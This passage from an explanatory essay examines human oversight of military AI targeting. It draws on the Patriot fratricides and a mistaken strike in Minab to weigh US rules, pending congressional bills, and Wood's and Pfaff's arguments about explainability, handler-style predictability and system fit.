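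A useful explanation would have been simply that the building is on the list because a map from a certain year shows a military base there. A careful reader would have seen the date and looked for a newer picture, but an attribution map of the pixels that mattered would not have prompted that check. If commanders did bypass warnings about old intelligence, however, they already had reason to check and went ahead anyway.

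### What the military's rules require

In 2020 the US Defense Department adopted five principles for AI, including that it should be "traceable". The relevant staff must understand the technology, and its methods, data sources and documentation must be open to audit. These requirements would help investigators after a strike like the one on Minab, but they don't require a system to give a reason for each output.

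The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, covers autonomy in weapons. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and to make the controls understandable to trained operators. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, points out that both the Department and the International Committee of the Red Cross name explainability as a factor in the responsible use of such weapons.

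The directive would not necessarily have prevented the Patriot deaths. It exempts some defensive systems from senior review if people supervise them and they protect a site from sudden or massed attacks. Hawley recalls that Patriot had long operated under a similar requirement for "positive human control", which nobody clearly defined and which a "warm body" at the controls could satisfy. The directive also deals with weapons, whereas Maven helps people decide where to aim them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) treats this wider use of AI as more urgent than autonomy.

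In January 2026 the Pentagon released its main new policy of the year, the AI Acceleration Strategy, which aims to spread AI across fighting, intelligence and administration. A memorandum by President Trump calls for "rigorous oversight" as this happens, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Tsotniashvili, an expert the journal interviewed, warned that the executive branch can waive or quietly revise the Pentagon's directives without asking Congress.

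Members of Congress have proposed firmer rules. Just Security compares six Senate bills, nearly all of which require some form of human control, although none fully defines it. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would test reliability by requiring evidence that AI systems involved in the use of force make no more errors than trained human operators. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would have operators assess whether each output complies with the law, so they would need grounds for judging each case. A House bill would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). A Senate committee has included some rules on military AI in its draft of the annual defence bill, but it is uncertain whether they will pass the full Congress, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel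 Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

The Red Cross recommended in 2021 that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Because the recommendation concerns effects, a commander could meet this standard by knowing what the weapon will do in a given place, without being able to say why it selected one object over another. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems for purely military use.

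### Explanation, predictability and fit

The Defense Department argued for explainable AI, and for DARPA's programme, on the grounds that soldiers need to know why a system reached its output in order to trust it appropriately. Many of the Senate bills similarly aim for operators to understand a system well enough to notice its errors and challenge its recommendations. The Patriot case fits this view poorly, because the system's criteria were explicit and crews still trusted a wrong classification. The Minab case may support it, if showing a source and its date beside the target would have led somebody to check.

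Wood, a philosopher, agrees that explanations help engineers build a system and find its faults but doubts that they help soldiers much. If a weapon operates unsupervised, nobody is there to read its explanations. If someone supervises it, a short explanation may omit the fact that mattered, and a long one takes too long to read in combat. Explanations may also give commanders the false impression that anyone who can read them can operate the system safely.

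Wood would rather pair each system with a handler who has trained with it and can predict its behaviour, as the soldiers who handle assault dogs can. For example, Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in a pet dog, Buddy, and knows which ones mean that Buddy is about to eat something he shouldn't. A stranger with a written description of all six would be much worse at predicting this.

Hawley's account of the F/A-18 case supports Wood, since the officer failed to predict what Patriot would do. Wood's own example is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. Wood blames overconfidence in the ship's combat system and poor cooperation between people and machines, rather than opacity.

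The Tornado case fits less well. Wood assumes that designers acting in good faith will set their weapons to avoid false alarms, even if the weapons then miss some real targets. Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad, which made it less likely to miss a real missile but more likely to raise a false alarm. Buddy's owner also learns from a walk every day, whereas missile crews rarely see a real attack. An Army general described their job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The battery that shot down the Tornado had just engaged a real missile successfully, which gave its crew more reason to trust the system.

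Learning Maven's behavior the way a handler learns a dog's would be even harder, because Maven has tens of thousands of users and its models can change. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over safeguards, and signed a contract with OpenAI. A new model may look the same on the screen but fail in different situations, so users would have to learn how it behaves from the beginning.

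Pfaff (2026), of the US Army War College, argues in *From Reliability to Fit* that reliability is a good basis for trust only when somebody can check the output. If a network labels a vehicle as a tank, an analyst can look at the picture, and engineers can retrain the network if the label was wrong. But when a language model proposes a plan or predicts the enemy's intentions, nobody can check the answer in advance. Even the outcome may not show whether the answer was good, because a good plan can fail and a bad one can succeed by luck. Pfaff adds that a very reliable system can be especially dangerous, because people stop watching it.

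Pfaff therefore wants commanders to ask how well the whole arrangement of people, software and data fits its surroundings. They should judge whether it presents the relevant facts clearly, explains them plausibly, and revises its explanations when events turn out differently. In an example from *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), software detects that enemy armoured vehicles are too spread out for defence but too irregularly placed for an attack. The staff suspect a feint, or an attempt to protect something valuable such as air defences, so they search for radio signals and supply trucks that would support one idea or the other. They can investigate what the software detected without having to accept its conclusion.

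This is good advice for planning. It also helps explain Patriot's failure in Iraq, where a system suited to skies with many missiles had to operate among many friendly aircraft. But even if the system had been a good fit overall, the crew could not have known from that whether the symbol on their display was a missile. Pfaff would have commanders assess fit over repeated cycles of decisions and feedback, but Patriot had only 11 engagements, two of which killed friendly aircrew. Bombing can provide even poorer feedback, because video of a collapsed building may not show whether the people inside were soldiers.

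Pfaff compares trust in such a system to trust in one's own senses, and says that predators need to catch only enough of their prey to survive. That standard may be reasonable for gaining an advantage over an enemy, but it is a poor one for verifying a target. Unlike a predator, which goes hungry if it chases the wrong animal, a commander who picks the wrong building may kill everyone in it.

Other critics think that speed can make human review meaningless even when the software explains its recommendations. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* warns that as these tools become normal, armed forces may give up human consideration for speed. Just Security points to Lavender, an Israeli targeting system whose operators reportedly often treated its recommendations as if a human had made the decision. This is the kind of automation bias seen in laboratory studies, but operators have far less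 time to correct it and the consequences are far worse.

The complaint about Patriot's speed is true but not very helpful, because an incoming missile leaves little time and a crew that always waited for certainty would sometimes die. The remedies have to come before an attack, through narrower criteria, better communications and practice with false alarms.

Buildings don't move, so there is often more time to check them before an attack. An attacker may still need to hurry to preserve surprise, or to strike before a mobile launcher beside the building can drive away, but much of the urgency comes from the attacker's own plan. The law requires attackers to verify targets as far as is feasible, so a commander who could have waited a day has less excuse for not checking than a Patriot crew with one minute to decide. Explanations are also more useful when there is more time, provided they lead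 to evidence somebody can examine.

The House bill's requirement for a source that does not use AI is sensible, but that source must also be independent of the one the software used. At the Patriot command centre, a second battery confirmed the first one's mistake. An old paper map of Minab could have confirmed Maven's mistake in the same way. Commanders would do better to require a recent, dated observation of each fixed target and to give their staff enough time to get one.
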